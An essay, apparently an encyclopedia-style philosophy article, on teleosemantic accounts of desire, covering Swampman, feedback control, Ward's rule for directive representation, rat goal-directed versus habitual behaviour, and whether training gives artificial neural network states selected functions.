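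A different difficulty arises when two results have always occurred together. Suppose everything edible that a rat has found was also red. Its feeding behaviour persisted because the food was edible, since the rat would have gained just as much from green food. A perfect correlation in the past therefore doesn't always leave a function undetermined.

This reply doesn't work if both results helped the behaviour to persist. Garson and Papineau note that the "rogue" process also operates in ordinary learning. When a hungry rat finds food, the food causes dopamine release, which strengthens the neural connections that led the rat to it. So the rat's behaviour has the functions of obtaining food and causing dopamine release. They say the second function normally goes unnoticed. This is harmless as a claim about functions, but if a desire is for whatever it has the function of producing, every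 learned desire would be partly a desire for dopamine. Dretske's account of reward has the same problem. Papineau's test of what we pursue for its own sake might exclude dopamine, but that test doesn't come from the history of selection.

### Swampman

In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a swamp and, by chance, produces an exact physical duplicate of a person. This "Swampman" walks, talks and reaches for water when his throat is dry. But he has no ancestors and has never learned anything, so on a historical theory none of his states has a function. His states can't have derived functions either, because a mechanism without a function can't pass one on to its products. The theory therefore seems to imply that Swampman doesn't want water.

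Teleosemanticists disagree about how long Swampman's states would lack content. Lalor (1998), in *Swampman, Etiology, and Content*, reports Neander's view that Swampman could acquire at best "replica-beliefs" and "replica-desires", because real learning depends on abilities that evolved. Lalor thinks Swampman's states would acquire content almost at once. Suppose Swampman comes into existence with his hand about to shoo away a fly. He would stop if there were no fly, but if there is one, he follows it with his eyes and keeps waving. Lalor holds that the states controlling his hand are then already about the fly.

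Shea accepts that a newly formed swamp system represents nothing, but argues that this is the right result for simple systems. He imagines one accidental machine that reliably catches moving objects and another that reliably lets them glance off the edge of its hand. Suppose a further accident makes the first machine behave like the second. Shea thinks that nothing about a machine with no past could determine whether it has started to fail or started to succeed at something else. Once catching objects has helped to shape the machine's behaviour, catching them is its task and dropping them is a failure.

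This argument is persuasive for machines of this kind. But Shea allows that a swamp *human* might have thoughts from the first moment, so his reply doesn't settle whether Swampman wants water.

Papineau used to say that a good theory could overrule our intuitions about Swampman, until a graduate student, Eilert Sundt-Ohlsen, asked him whether it would be all right to eat Swamppeople. If they had no beliefs or desires, they could have no plans or projects, and most people think it is acceptable to kill animals that have none. Papineau agreed that eating Swamppeople would be wrong.

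Papineau now distinguishes the everyday role of desires from the states that fill that role in the actual world, and takes teleosemantics to be a theory of those states. He compares it to the theory that water is H₂O. A traveller dying of thirst would gladly drink another liquid that did the same job, but this is no objection to the theory. Similarly, we might care about Swampman because his states fill the role of desires, even if they have no history. Whether we should call them desires depends on how we use the word, and Papineau thinks teleosemantics is compatible with either answer.

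Peter Schulte objected that the comparison with water is misleading. Being made of H₂O explains why water behaves as it does, but a state's history doesn't seem to explain its present behaviour, since Swampman's states behave the same way without that history. Papineau (2022) answers in *Swampman, teleosemantics and kind essences* that the essence of a natural kind has to explain why certain features occur together across its members. Swallows, insect-eating bats and dragonflies all have acute senses, large mouths or beaks and the ability to swoop, because selection independently shaped each of them to catch insects in flight. Similarly, representational systems evolved many times, and they share features because selection shaped them all to fit animals' behaviour to their circumstances.

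This answers Schulte's objection for representations of an animal's surroundings but doesn't obviously extend to desires. Papineau lists five shared features, including the ability to recognise the same thing from different stimuli and the use of intermediate representations, such as those of edges in vision. These features mainly concern states that stand in for present circumstances. He would need to show that desires also have a set of features that go together, and that their history explains why. This seems possible, since many animals need to pursue the same few goals in different ways, but he doesn't try to show it in the paper.

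Peters (2014), in *Teleosemantics, Swampman, and Strong Representationalism*, argues that teleosemanticists can't dismiss the Swampman objection because Swampman is imaginary, and offers a version of it that doesn't depend on him. Richmond (2023), in *What really lives in the swamp?*, suggests that an imaginary case can still illustrate how scientists reason about representation.

### Functions without history

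*Teleosemantics without Etiology* (Nanay 2014) avoids the problem by defining functions without reference to the past. Roughly, the function of a heart is to pump blood if its pumping blood *would* contribute to the animal's fitness. More precisely, some fairly realistic possible situations in which the heart pumps blood and thereby contributes to fitness must be closer to the actual situation than any in which it pumps blood without contributing to fitness. Swampman's heart meets this condition. A heart that has stopped can also meet it, so the definition allows for failure.

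Nanay also argues that historical theories are circular. They explain a heart's function by what earlier hearts did, but on the most plausible view, something is a heart because it has the function of pumping blood. Millikan's definition seems to avoid this circle because it groups hearts by copying rather than by function.

Shea objects to theories of this kind because far too many effects would be beneficial in some situation, and because a future benefit can't explain why an animal behaves as it does now. Nanay limits the number of effects by considering only realistic situations, but accepts that the choice of situations depends on what we are trying to explain.

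Nanay's definition doesn't help with new desires. He applies his theory only to the simple representations that guide actions, such as the representation of a cup's position and size when someone reaches for it, and deliberately leaves out beliefs and desires. If we extended the theory to desires, it would probably give the wrong result for the Everest climber. In the most realistic situations in which her desire gets her up the mountain backward, it doesn't increase her fitness and may well kill her. So her desire would not have the function of getting her to climb it. The desire never to have children could hardly have the function of getting itself fulfilled either.

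### Are desires worse off than beliefs?

Novelty alone is no more of a problem for teleosemantic accounts of desire than for those of belief. The belief that someone has climbed Everest backward is as new as the desire to do it, and Swampman initially has no history of selection behind either his beliefs or his desires.

But the chameleon example fits beliefs better than desires. A belief is supposed to match the world as the chameleon's skin is supposed to match the flowerpot, and in both cases the surroundings determine what would count as a match. An infant who sees a new face can therefore acquire a state about that particular person without having any concepts. The surroundings don't determine the object of a new desire in this way. Its object must come from concepts unless a history of reward picks it out.

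These concepts seem to depend on beliefs for their content. The man who confused candyfloss with fibreglass discovered his mistake because his *judgments* contradicted each other. Merely wanting the stuff on Monday and not on Tuesday would not have shown that anything was wrong with his concept. So beliefs come before new desires in the order of explanation, the reverse of Papineau's order.

Papineau's order could still be right for the most basic desires. Thirst has its object because of what it did for our ancestors, and this helps give content to beliefs about water. Such beliefs could help people form concepts, which they could then combine into desires nobody has had before. On this view, the desire to climb Everest backward depends on a great deal of earlier thought, whereas an animal with no concepts can want water.

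## Desires and mere feedback control

When a person's blood becomes too concentrated, she feels thirsty, and her hypothalamus releases vasopressin, a hormone that makes her kidneys return more water to the blood. Selection presumably favoured both responses because they correct the concentration. Papineau takes thirst to be a desire for water. Hardly anyone thinks that vasopressin is a desire or a command to the kidneys, but Millikan's definitions make it hard to explain why it isn't.

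### Hormones, thermostats and governors

The hypothalamus has the function of producing vasopressin, and the kidneys have the function of responding to it. Their response helps only if the blood is too concentrated, so by Millikan's definitions vasopressin describes the blood as too concentrated. It also directs the kidneys to return water to the blood, because that is what it is supposed to make them do. According to the liberality objection, a theory with such results counts far too many things as representations. *Liberal Representationalism* (Artiga 2016) borrows the vasopressin case from Peter Schulte and adds one from Kim Sterelny. In Sterelny's case, the salivary glands produce saliva and the digestive system uses it, so saliva might represent food.

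Tools and machines have selected functions too, on Millikan's theory. In a simple thermostat, a metal strip bends as the room cools and closes a switch that starts the boiler. The bend seems to describe the room as cold and to direct the boiler to heat it. The Watt governor, which kept steam engines running at a steady speed, has two weighted arms that spin with the engine. When the engine speeds up, the arms rise and a linkage partly closes the steam valve, which slows the engine. When the engine slows, the arms fall and the valve opens. Millikan accepted in 2021 that the arms of a working governor represent the pressure in the engine's cylinder.

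Her conditions do exclude some cases, such as contractions of the biceps. The biceps moves the bones of the forearm, but those bones don't have the function of responding to it by doing something different, so the contraction has no consumer.

### Limiting cases

Millikan replies that the simplest signals are representations in the way that zero is a number. Millikan explains in *Some Different Ways to Think* (2008) that the nerve signal that triggers an eyeblink, unlike a bee dance, varies only in when it occurs. Ideally it occurs when something is approaching the eye, which is also when the eye should blink. Adrenalin in the blood likewise indicates only that something calls for a burst of strenuous activity. Millikan calls such signals "zero cases" and says that primitive states of this kind hardly deserve to be called representations.

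Mathematicians count zero as a number because arithmetic works better with it. Similarly, a theory that starts with signals that vary only in time can explain bee dances by adding further ways for a signal to vary. But this reply doesn't help with the governor. Its arms can take any angle within their range, and each angle corresponds to a speed and to an opening of the valve, so the governor is more like a bee dance than like adrenalin. A lack of variation therefore doesn't explain our reluctance to say that the governor wants the engine to run steadily.

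Artiga defends the liberal view more directly. Critics such as Tyler Burge and Michael Rescorla argue that causes and functions fully explain simple mechanisms, so calling their states representations adds nothing. Artiga replies that if teleosemantics is right, being a representation just is having a producer and a consumer with certain functions. An explanation that cites these functions therefore already cites the representation, just as one that cites H₂O already cites water. He is willing to accept that vasopressin is a representation, and notes that biologists compare hormones with signals in the nervous system. In *Strong Liberal Representationalism*, Artiga also argues that treating simple detectors as representations helps explain behaviour and usefully guides research.

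His reply shows that critics can't refute teleosemantics just by describing a hormone without the word "representation". But one could defend almost any definition the same way. If someone defined a representation as anything with a function, every explanation that cited the heart's function would also cite a representation. We still need a reason to group hormones with beliefs and desires.

### The job description challenge

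William Ramsey asks for such a reason in his job description challenge (*Representation Reconsidered*, 2007). An answer has to explain both what a state does in its system and how its having content is relevant to what it does.

Ward draws two constraints on an account of representation from Ramsey's discussion. The account should respect the everyday idea of representation, which covers things like maps, memories and hand signals. It should also be neither so strict that it excludes useful cases nor so loose that almost everything counts as a representation. A door stop, for example, does not represent the instruction "stop moving here".

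Nearly all of Ramsey's everyday examples are descriptive, so Ward adds directive ones, such as blueprints, furniture assembly instructions, and the footprints on the floor of an airport body scanner that show people where to stand. The usual answers to the challenge don't fit these examples. Many philosophers say that a representation tracks something in the world, but the footprints don't track anyone's feet. Others say that a representation can occur when the thing it represents is absent. This is notable for a memory of a bagel but normal for a blueprint, which usually exists before the house is built.

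### Ward's rule

According to Ward, saying that a state has directive content helps explain how a system gets the same result in circumstances that require different behaviour. Someone who intends to get the last ingredient for dinner might go to a shop, ask a neighbour or look in the garden, depending on the time and how much cash they have. The intention explains why each of these actions would end with the ingredient in their kitchen.

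On Ward's rule, a directive state is a representation if and only if it makes a specific contribution to an outcome and could bring about that outcome through different behaviours. Such a state is decoupled from any particular behaviour, though not from the outcome. A contribution is specific, roughly, if small changes in the state would make small changes in the outcome. The specificity requirement implies that the states of the cerebellum that keep a person balanced while she throws a ball don't represent throwing, even though she couldn't throw without them.

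The rule gives these results for four of Ward's examples:

| State | Outcome | How the state can bring it about | Representation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A contraction of the heart | Nutrients travel round the body | Only by pushing the blood | No |
| The firing of a motoneuron, a nerve cell that controls a muscle | The muscle contracts | Only by releasing a chemical where the nerve meets the muscle | No |
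| The angle of the governor's arms | The steam valve opens or closes | Only by moving the linkage | No |
| A grasping signal in the premotor cortex | The hand grasps an object | With different fingers or along different paths | Yes |

The rule concerns what a state *could* do. Suppose a person's grasping signal has always led to the same finger movements, but would lead her to use other fingers if she injured one. The signal is still a representation, because it explains why she would manage to grasp things after the injury. Millikan describes premotor cells in monkeys that fit this description fairly well. They fire according to the immediate end of a hand movement, such as grasping a small piece of food with the fingers. However, they also fire when the monkey sees another monkey do the same thing, so they may describe actions as well as direct them.

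The result for the governor depends on treating the opening of the valve as the outcome. The governor is supposed to keep the engine at a steady speed, which it does by opening the valve when the load is heavy and closing it when the load is light. The angle of the arms doesn't specify this speed, since the angle changes whenever the engine speeds up or slows down. But suppose the governor has a screw that sets the speed. A small turn of the screw changes the speed slightly, and the governor then keeps the engine at the new speed through whatever valve movements the load requires. The position of the screw seems to satisfy Ward's rule.

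The dial of a thermostat that controls both a heater and an air conditioner also satisfies Ward's rule. Setting the dial to 20 degrees leads to heating in winter and cooling in summer. Ward could accept these results, since people already treat the dial as a kind of instruction. But then the rule, though much stricter than Millikan's conditions, does not separate desires from feedback control.

### Counting behaviours

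Ward also recognises that the rule depends on how finely we count behaviours. A motoneuron meets its muscle in several places, so one could say it has several ways of making the muscle contract. The heart can pump blood at 80 or 90 beats per minute. If we count these as different behaviours, the heart and the motoneuron satisfy the rule after all. Theories of perception have a similar problem, because an object that moves one millimetre farther away could count as a new stimulus.

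Ward suggests that scientists' purposes might determine which differences count. But whether a state is a representation would then depend on what somebody wants to explain. Alternatively, two behaviours might count as different only if the system that uses the state treats them as different. Ward is not sure that anyone can develop this idea without circularity.

Selected functions could help here. The grasping signal doesn't specify which fingers to use, and later parts of the motor system have the function of selecting fingers that suit the object. Nothing in a muscle has the function of selecting between nerve junctions to suit the circumstances. Nerves and hormones adjust the heart's rate to the body's needs before the heart contracts, so the contraction leaves nothing for a later system to select. If we count only differences that a consumer has the function of fitting to the circumstances,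 the heart and the motoneuron fail the test, as they should, while the thermostat that can heat or cool still passes.

### Varying functions and active consumers

Carolyn Price, whose 2001 account Ward discusses, looks for movements whose function varies with the occasion. A woman may raise her arm to wave to a friend or to keep the sun out of her eyes. To explain why raising it was appropriate, we have to mention her goal at the time. The movement of the blood always has the same function, so we can explain it without mentioning a goal.

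Ward objects that, on this reading of Price, how a system works inside makes no difference. A bacterium may whip its tail to escape danger, reach food or move towards light. The function of the movement varies, yet the bacterium might be far too simple to represent any of these goals.

Price may also mean that different inner states must cause the movement when it has different functions. Bee dances meet this condition, because the same flying movement can take a bee to different places depending on the wind, and a different dance causes it in each case. Ward replies that a behaviour with a single function could still involve a directive representation. For example, an animal might always return to its birthplace to mate, swimming in water and flying in the air. A state that produced whichever movement was necessary would help explain how the animal gets home.

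This example supports Price more than Ward allows. If the animal's navigation system can lead only to its birthplace, nothing needs to specify the destination. A state that merely switches this system on doesn't make a specific contribution in Ward's sense, because no change in that state would send the animal anywhere else. If the state had other settings for other destinations, it would make a specific contribution, but then the functions of the animal's movements would vary too.

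Patrick Butlin focuses on the consumer instead. In a flintlock pistol, pulling the trigger makes a flint strike steel, and the spark ignites the powder. The spark has a producer and a consumer, but it would be odd to call it an instruction to explode. For Butlin, the powder is too passive to use a representation. Some ants, by contrast, rush towards the source of an alarm chemical. This response is stereotyped, but ants also turn and run for many other reasons, so the chemical affects when they do something they can also do without it.

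Butlin denies that a consumer is active just because it can respond to one signal in several ways. Silk trees fold their leaves at night under the influence of a chemical that acts on the joints. Suppose they also made a second chemical that sometimes blocked the effect of the first. The joints would then have two responses to the first chemical but would be no more active than before. Ward's rule is similar to the condition Butlin rejects, but it requires different behaviours that lead to the *same* outcome. The example doesn't count against Ward's rule, because a folded leaf and an open leaf are different outcomes.

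Butlin proposes that a state is a representation if the mechanism that responds to it is separate from the mechanism that generates the behaviour. An ant presumably detects the alarm chemical with one mechanism and runs with another. In the silk tree, by contrast, the chemical acts on channels that are part of the joint that moves the leaf. Butlin offers this only as a sufficient condition, and he finds it hard to apply inside the brain, where it isn't always clear which behaviour a state causes.

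Central heating seems to meet this condition. The switch that responds to the thermostat is separate from the burner, and a timer can start the burner too. The thermostat's electrical signal would then be a representation, and heating engineers describe it as a "call for heat". Perhaps we should accept this and deny only that the thermostat *wants* the room to be warm.

### What practical inference adds

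Millikan describes an early step from a reflex towards a desire. A frog snaps at a passing fly even when it is full. For its first few days, a rat pup likewise turns and sucks whenever a nipple touches its face, hungry or not. A few days later, it does so only when hungry. In Millikan's terms, its hunger signal now indicates a lack of nourishment and demands that the pup remedy it. But the pup can't do this unless there is a nipple for it to detect. It can therefore have a goal without the means to reach it, although sucking is still the only thing its hunger can make it do.

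Human desires combine with beliefs of almost any kind in practical inference, which is reasoning from what one wants and believes to what to do. A thermostat's states can combine in only one way. When it is set to 20 degrees and registers 17, it turns on the heating, and one could describe this as practical inference from a "desire" and a "belief". If a woman wants to be warm and the room is cold because someone left a window open, she can close it. If the boiler is broken, she can put on a jumper or borrow a heater. Unlike the thermostat, she has beliefs about which actions lead to which results. She can also go on wanting to be warm when she can't think of anything that would help.

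But practical inference can't replace selected functions as an account of content. Classical computational theories of the mind treat beliefs and desires as inner symbols with different causal roles. *Representation in classical computational theories*, a chapter of Ramsey's book, describes how a machine can produce the symbol "Q" from "P" and "if P then Q" by responding only to the symbols' shapes. The chapter argues that if symbols count as representations only because they behave like beliefs and desires, it is unclear whether they represent anything. A teleosemanticist would say that the symbols also need functions.

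### Goals and habits in rats

Psychologists can test whether an animal acts because of what it expects to get. In an experiment that Christopher Adams published in 1982, hungry rats learned to press a lever for sugar pellets. One group made 100 rewarded presses and another made 500. Some rats in each group then received pellets together with injections of lithium chloride, which made them ill, so they came to dislike the pellets. Others received the pellets and injections at separate times and did not develop this aversion. Finally, the rats could press the lever again, but it produced no pellets, so they couldn't learn during the test that pressing now led to something unpleasant.

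Among the rats with 100 rewarded presses, those that had come to dislike the sugar pellets pressed less than the others, but among the rats with 500, disliking the pellets made little difference. Psychologists call the first group's pressing goal-directed, because it depends on what the animal expects to get and how much it values that outcome. The heavily trained rats pressed out of habit, prompted by the lever itself whether or not they still liked the pellets.

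Selected functions alone do not explain this difference. In both groups, the brain connections behind the pressing persisted because pressing produced food, so on Garson and Papineau's view of learning, they have the function of getting food. The heavily trained rats have more of this history. But it would be strange to say that a rat presses a lever because it wants pellets it has learned to avoid.

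Ward's rule does better. A rat can press a lever with either paw, so its habit may involve a state that directs it to push the lever down. But if the lever jammed and the rat could get pellets by pulling a chain, the habit would not lead it to the chain, whereas a desire for pellets might if the rat had learned what the chain does.

Still, the rule doesn't require a state to be sensitive to the value of its outcome. An animal might know a dozen ways to get sugar and keep using them after sugar has made it ill. It might be too strict to say that such an animal doesn't want sugar. People can crave a drug after they have stopped enjoying it, and may make elaborate plans to get it. We would normally say that they want the drug, so practical inference seems a better mark of desire than sensitivity to value. Lowering the value of an outcome is still a useful test, because if an animal then stops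 pursuing it, its action must have depended on the outcome it expected.

### Is hunger a desire?

In 2017 Butlin argued that hunger is a drive, not a desire. On his view, desires belong to the system that controls goal-directed action by combining information about the value of outcomes with information about which actions lead to them. Hunger affects how much an animal values food, but does not itself represent food as a goal.

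Experiments that Bernard Balleine published in 1992 support this distinction. Rats that were not hungry learned to press a lever for food pellets. Balleine later made them hungry and tested them without giving them any pellets. They pressed more than before only if they had already eaten such pellets while hungry. If hunger were a desire for food, any hungry rat that had learned what the lever produced should have pressed more at once. Instead, the rats seem to have needed to find out how good the pellets were to eat when hungry.

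Alternatively, the rats may have wanted food, or relief from hunger, but lacked the belief that these particular pellets would provide it. So the experiments show that hunger doesn't automatically make a rat want a particular food, but not that hunger is never a desire for anything.

If Butlin is right, Papineau's thirsty monkey has both a drive and a desire. The drive's function is to get water into the monkey, and the desire is a further state that represents drinking as valuable. The desire also seems partly descriptive, because the monkey may find that the water is foul and that drinking it wasn't valuable after all. By Millikan's definitions too, a desire may describe its object as beneficial. The desire is directive because the monkey's brain uses it to choose what to do.

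### Function and cognitive structure

Vasopressin and the desire for a glass of water both have the function of getting more water into the blood, so this function alone can't explain why only the second is a desire. We also need to consider how the system is organised, but a teleosemanticist can describe that organisation in terms of functions too. A desire could be a directive representation whose consumer has the function of choosing between actions by using beliefs about their results. The woman's decision-making apparatus has this function, but kidneys, boilers and steam valves don't. The history of selection would still help determine what she wants.

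An animal's history of rewards would not be enough to show that it has such a desire. All of Adams's rats learned to press for the same pellets, but with more of the same training, their pressing depended less on whether they wanted them. To find out whether a rat wants the pellets, we have to make them less attractive, or block its usual way of getting them, and see what it does.

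## Whether training gives a network's states functions

Adams's rats acquired their habits through reward, and on some teleosemantic views this gave connections in their brains new functions. Engineers shape artificial neural networks with feedback too. A network's *weights*, the numbers that set the strengths of its connections, normally stay fixed once training ends. Its *activations* are temporary values that it computes from each input. If neither has a selected function, a network's states represent nothing on any historical version of teleosemantics.

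### How training changes a weight

Imagine a network that simply multiplies its input by a single weight. The weight is 0.5, the input is 2 and the correct output is 3. The network outputs 1, and if we measure error by the square of the difference, the error is 4. The training program works out the gradient, which is the rate at which the error would change if the weight changed. Here the gradient is −8, so a higher weight would mean a lower error. The program therefore raises the weight by a small step:

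new weight = 0.5 − 0.05 × (−8) = 0.9.

With the same input, the network now outputs 1.8, and the error is 1.44. In a large network, the program adjusts billions of weights together and repeats this for a great many examples. Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) describes a language model that receives the first sentence of *Anna Karenina* without its last word. The program then adjusts the weights to make "way" more probable.

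### Is this selection?

Natural selection acts on variants that arise without regard to their usefulness, whereas gradient training calculates which changes would reduce error and makes them. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that this difference doesn't matter to teleosemantics, because both processes optimise something and so set a goal and a standard for pursuing it normally. The function of a configuration of weights depends on how it helps to reduce error.

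Selected functions do not seem to require random variation. If mutations had tended to be useful, hearts would still be for pumping blood, as long as they persisted because they pumped it. But gradient training differs from natural selection in another way. A selected function comes from what earlier items actually did. When training first raises a weight to 0.9, no earlier weight of 0.9 has reduced any error, and the training program sets that value because of the effect it would have.

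Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, offers a better reason to think that training creates functions. Training preserves combinations of weights that have the right effects and modifies those that have the wrong ones. By the end, a weight has usually kept its value because of what it does, since over many rounds the program would have changed it if a change had seemed likely to lower the error.

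Something can persist because of an effect it has without having that effect as its function. In an example from Christopher Boorse that Butlin discusses, a leak in a gas hose persists because the gas poisons anyone who tries to mend it, but poisoning people is not the leak's function. Butlin points out that learning methods, unlike leaks, have functions, which come from evolution in animals and from designers in machines.

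Networks can also evolve by a process much closer to natural selection. In *Evolving artificial minds and brains*, Mandik, Collins and Vereschagin simulated worms modelled on *C. elegans*. Each worm steered with a network of five cells, only one of which was a sensor. They fixed the worms' bodies and wiring by hand and let only the weights mutate. Fitness was the distance a worm travelled in its lifetime, so worms did better if they swam fast and found food, which prolonged life.

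After 240 million steps of the program, the worms whose steering cells all had two-way connections could follow a chemical trail to food. Worms with no sensor ate only what they bumped into, and worms whose signals travelled in one direction gained nothing from having a sensor. According to the researchers, a single sensor can't show where the food is unless the worm compares the present concentration with an earlier one, and the two-way connections serve as a memory.

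Mandik and colleagues explain content by information and structural similarity, not by function. But a teleosemanticist could say that the memory signal represents the past concentration, because steering by it worked only when it matched that concentration.

They also describe earlier work by Ferrée and Lockery, who obtained similar steering through simulated annealing, which makes random changes to a single network and mostly keeps the ones that improve its score. Annealing therefore involves chance but no reproduction, and gradient training involves neither. All three methods could produce the same weights, and each would keep them because they steer a worm to food. It would be odd if only the method that involves reproduction gave them a function.

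Kingsbury, who holds that selection requires copying, might still insist on the difference. But the kind of competition Garson and Papineau require does happen inside networks. Goldstein and Levinstein describe an experiment in which a network learned a kind of addition. At first it memorised the training examples, getting all of them right but few others. Later it developed a general method, and the memorising components disappeared. On Shea's account, which Butlin follows here, learning from feedback creates functions whether or not we call it selection.

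### Training, design and use

The people who design a network and the people who keep using it may also give it functions. In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) imagine a bank using a network called SmartCredit, which learned to reproduce the credit scores that human assessors had given in millions of old cases. Cappelen and Dever suggest that the purpose of such a system might come from its designers' intentions, from something like its own survival, or from the system and its human users taken together, but they don't choose between these options.

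The sources can conflict. Suppose the old assessors unfairly marked down people from Lucie's part of town, but she would repay the whole loan early. Suppose also that the bank has kept SmartCredit, and copied it to other branches, because customers with high scores pay a lot of interest.

| Source of the function | What the score is supposed to match | Is 550 right for Lucie? |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The score an assessor would have given | Yes |
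| Designers' intentions | How likely she is to repay | No |
| Copying and continued use | How profitable her loan would be | Yes, since she would pay little interest |

These functions can form a chain, like covering the eye and keeping out grit. By matching the assessors' scores, SmartCredit usually predicts repayment, which usually helps the bank make money. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) similarly distinguishes a language model's proximate function, predicting the next token, from the ultimate functions it performs by doing so. But a chain doesn't settle which function determines whether Lucie's score is correct. Teleosemanticists have the same problem with the frog's signal.

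With SmartCredit, however, a different process is responsible for each link. A change in the weights that made the scores fairer to Lucie's neighbours would have increased the error, so the training program would have reversed it. The bank's profits could not affect individual weights either, because the bank kept or rejected whole models. And the designers presumably had no intentions about particular cells in the middle of the network. Lucie points to one whose output begins with 13,483 and asks what this number represents about her. If it represents anything, training has to explain why. The designers' intentions and the bank's reasons for keeping the system seem more relevant to the final score, because the bank uses that score to decide on loans.

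The Brains Blog's *Rethinking Biological Functions* raises the related objection that a newly invented gadget can have a clear function although nothing has selected it. Millikan can reply that the gadget derives its function from its inventor's intention. A network poses less of a problem because it already has a long training history when people first use it.

One objection is that content that depends on people in these ways would not really be the network's own. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) argues that if language models refer to things at all, they do so because human uses of language left traces in text, which training turned into stable numerical relations. But Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that most people's thoughts about enriched uranium also depend on what others have said or written. Those thoughts are still about uranium, whether or not anyone interprets them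 that way.

### Producers and consumers inside a network

In the networks behind most language models, each layer computes activations that later layers take as input. Suppose a model has to continue "I ate these". Goldstein and Levinstein explain how researchers could look for an activation that marks "these" as plural and change it to mark the word as singular. If "apple" then becomes more likely than "apples", later layers must be using the activation. The earlier layers would be its producer and the later layers its consumer.

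Researchers often look for such states with a probe, a separate program that they train to predict some fact from a network's activations. One network, Othello-GPT, learned the board game Othello only from lists of moves. Probes predicted from its activations whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. This alone doesn't show that the network represents the board, because the activations might contain only the list of moves, from which the probe could have computed the position. But when researchers altered the activations for a square, the network's moves changed to suit the altered board, so the network itself uses these states.

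*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks whether language models could be just as successful without states that refer to the world. Perhaps some could, but a state can have a function even if something else could do the same job. Hearts are for pumping blood, for example, although mechanical pumps can do it too.

These experiments show what later layers do with an activation, but not that they have the *function* of using it. For that we need the history of training. Let *E* be the error, *a* an activation and *w* a weight in an earlier layer that affects the error only through *a*. The gradient for *w* is then

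d*E*/d*w* = d*E*/d*a* × d*a*/d*w*.

The first factor on the right measures how the activation affects the error through the later layers, and the second measures how the weight affects the activation. If the later layers don't use the activation, the first factor is zero and the program doesn't change *w*. If they do use it, the program adjusts *w* to make the activation more useful to them and adjusts their weights to use it better. The part of the network that produces the activation and the layers that use it therefore adapt to each other, as Millikan requires of producers and consumers.

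The way networks are trained also helps answer a recent objection to teleosemantics. Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, argues that the theory can't explain how a system first comes to represent, because it assumes that something in the system already uses states according to what they are about. Wu thinks language models perform well without clearly having begun to represent. But a network's weights usually start out random, and at that point neither the earlier nor the later layers do anything useful. A weak connection between an activation and some feature of the input can reduce the error slightly, and the earlier and later layers then improve together, so nothing in the network has to use representations beforehand.

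Wu also requires that a false state count as a failure within the system's own organisation, not just for an observer. A network in use may never detect its errors, since the program that measured them during training is no longer running. But a frog that snaps at a pellet may not detect its mistake either. By this standard, many of the animal signals that teleosemanticists discuss would not be representations.

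A greater worry is that the gradient equation applies to nearly every activation in a network. If each activation has a producer and a consumer, networks contain far too many representations, just as bodies do if hormones count as representations. In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren (2026) ask researchers to identify which internal states carry content and how those states contribute to success and failure at particular tasks.

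In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. They found that larger models are more alike in which inputs they treat as similar, and suggested that models are converging on the structure of one underlying reality. Landau and Keren object that a similarity between two models doesn't determine what either of them represents. They also cite a 2026 study by Gröger and colleagues, who found that much of the similarity between models disappeared after they corrected for chance similarities, which are more common in larger models. Some local similarity remained.

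### States or only weights?

Goldstein and Levinstein assign functions to configurations of weights but contents to activations. The two need to be connected, because the training program keeps the weights and discards the activations. The gradient equation helps to connect them. The program changed the earlier weight because of what the activation did, so the effects of activations of that type explain why the weights are as they are. Similarly, a monkey inherits genes and not episodes of thirst, but it has those genes because of what such episodes did for its ancestors.

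An activation may also be new, as when a model receives a sentence that nobody has written before. Like the dance of the bee that danced at 84 degrees, it can still have a function if it follows a systematic rule that training favoured in other cases. Not every activation has a function, though. Some random initial weights may have survived training only because they made no difference, and their effects would then have no function, like the noise the heart makes.

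### Goals that arrive in a prompt

Butlin distinguishes the functions of a system's parts from the goals of the whole system. The parts of AlexNet, a network that labels images, have functions. But Butlin denies that AlexNet has goals, because its label for one picture has no effect on which picture comes next. Another network learned to play Atari games, and its training favoured moves that made later points possible, even if they scored nothing at the time. Butlin holds that this kind of training gives a system goals.

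A user can also give a model a goal that it has never had, such as booking a table for three at a vegetarian restaurant near the station. The request changes the model's activations but not its weights, so training can't have selected a state with this particular goal. The state could still have a derived function, as the chameleon's new colour does. If the model has the function of carrying out the requests in its prompts, the state that this prompt produces has the function of getting this table booked.

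This case is easier to explain than most new human desires because the prompt, which is part of the model's surroundings, specifies the goal. But the model's states still have to be about restaurants and tables, so this explanation also needs a theory of concepts.

The goal can be no more definite than the relation that training favoured. Suppose the user means to type "three" but types "thirty". If training favoured literal obedience, the state has the function of getting a table for thirty people. If it favoured whatever satisfied users, the state probably has the function of getting a table for three. If it favoured only accurate predictions of text, as the first stage of training a language model does, the state's function may not include booking a table.

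Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that learning *within* a prompt can create functions too. In an experiment they describe, prompts contained small grids of characters, with examples of words like "left" and "up" applied to positions in them. GPT-3 could then apply the words to new grids, even when the examples had rotated the directions. Coelho Mollo and Millière count this as genuine learning, although its effects don't outlast the prompt, because there is evidence that it is equivalent to a form of gradient training.

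But even if the result is equivalent, the history may differ. The examples in the prompt already contain the right answers, and nothing scores the model's own attempts, so past success isn't why any state persists. Derived functions seem to explain the case better. If the model has the function of continuing whatever pattern a prompt sets, and the top of the grid is labelled "left" in these examples, then "left" is the right answer for a character at the top.

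### Copies, accidents and imitations

Companies often run many copies of the same trained model. On Millikan's definition, functions pass to copies, so the states of each copy have the functions that training gave the original. Butlin holds that agents are particular running systems, not abstract algorithms. But on Butlin's view, a system can still be an agent after its weights stop changing, because its outputs still result from past learning. This reasoning seems to apply to copies too, since the same learning explains their outputs.

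Copies of a network may later differ in function. Suppose a lender uses its copy of SmartCredit to find people with low scores and sell them expensive loans, and keeps it because this works. The activations inside that copy still have the functions they got from training, but its final score has acquired a new one.

Suppose that a faulty disk produces, by chance, a file identical to SmartCredit's weights. This is a digital Swampman, and on a historical theory its states have no functions at first, even though no test of the two files' contents could tell them apart. For Landau and Keren, Swampman raises a central question about AI, whether content requires the right origin or can also come from learning, design and stable use. The accidental network could acquire functions if people kept it because it worked. If engineers generated billions of random files and kept the one that gave the best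 scores, they would be selecting it for its effects, even though it first arose by chance.

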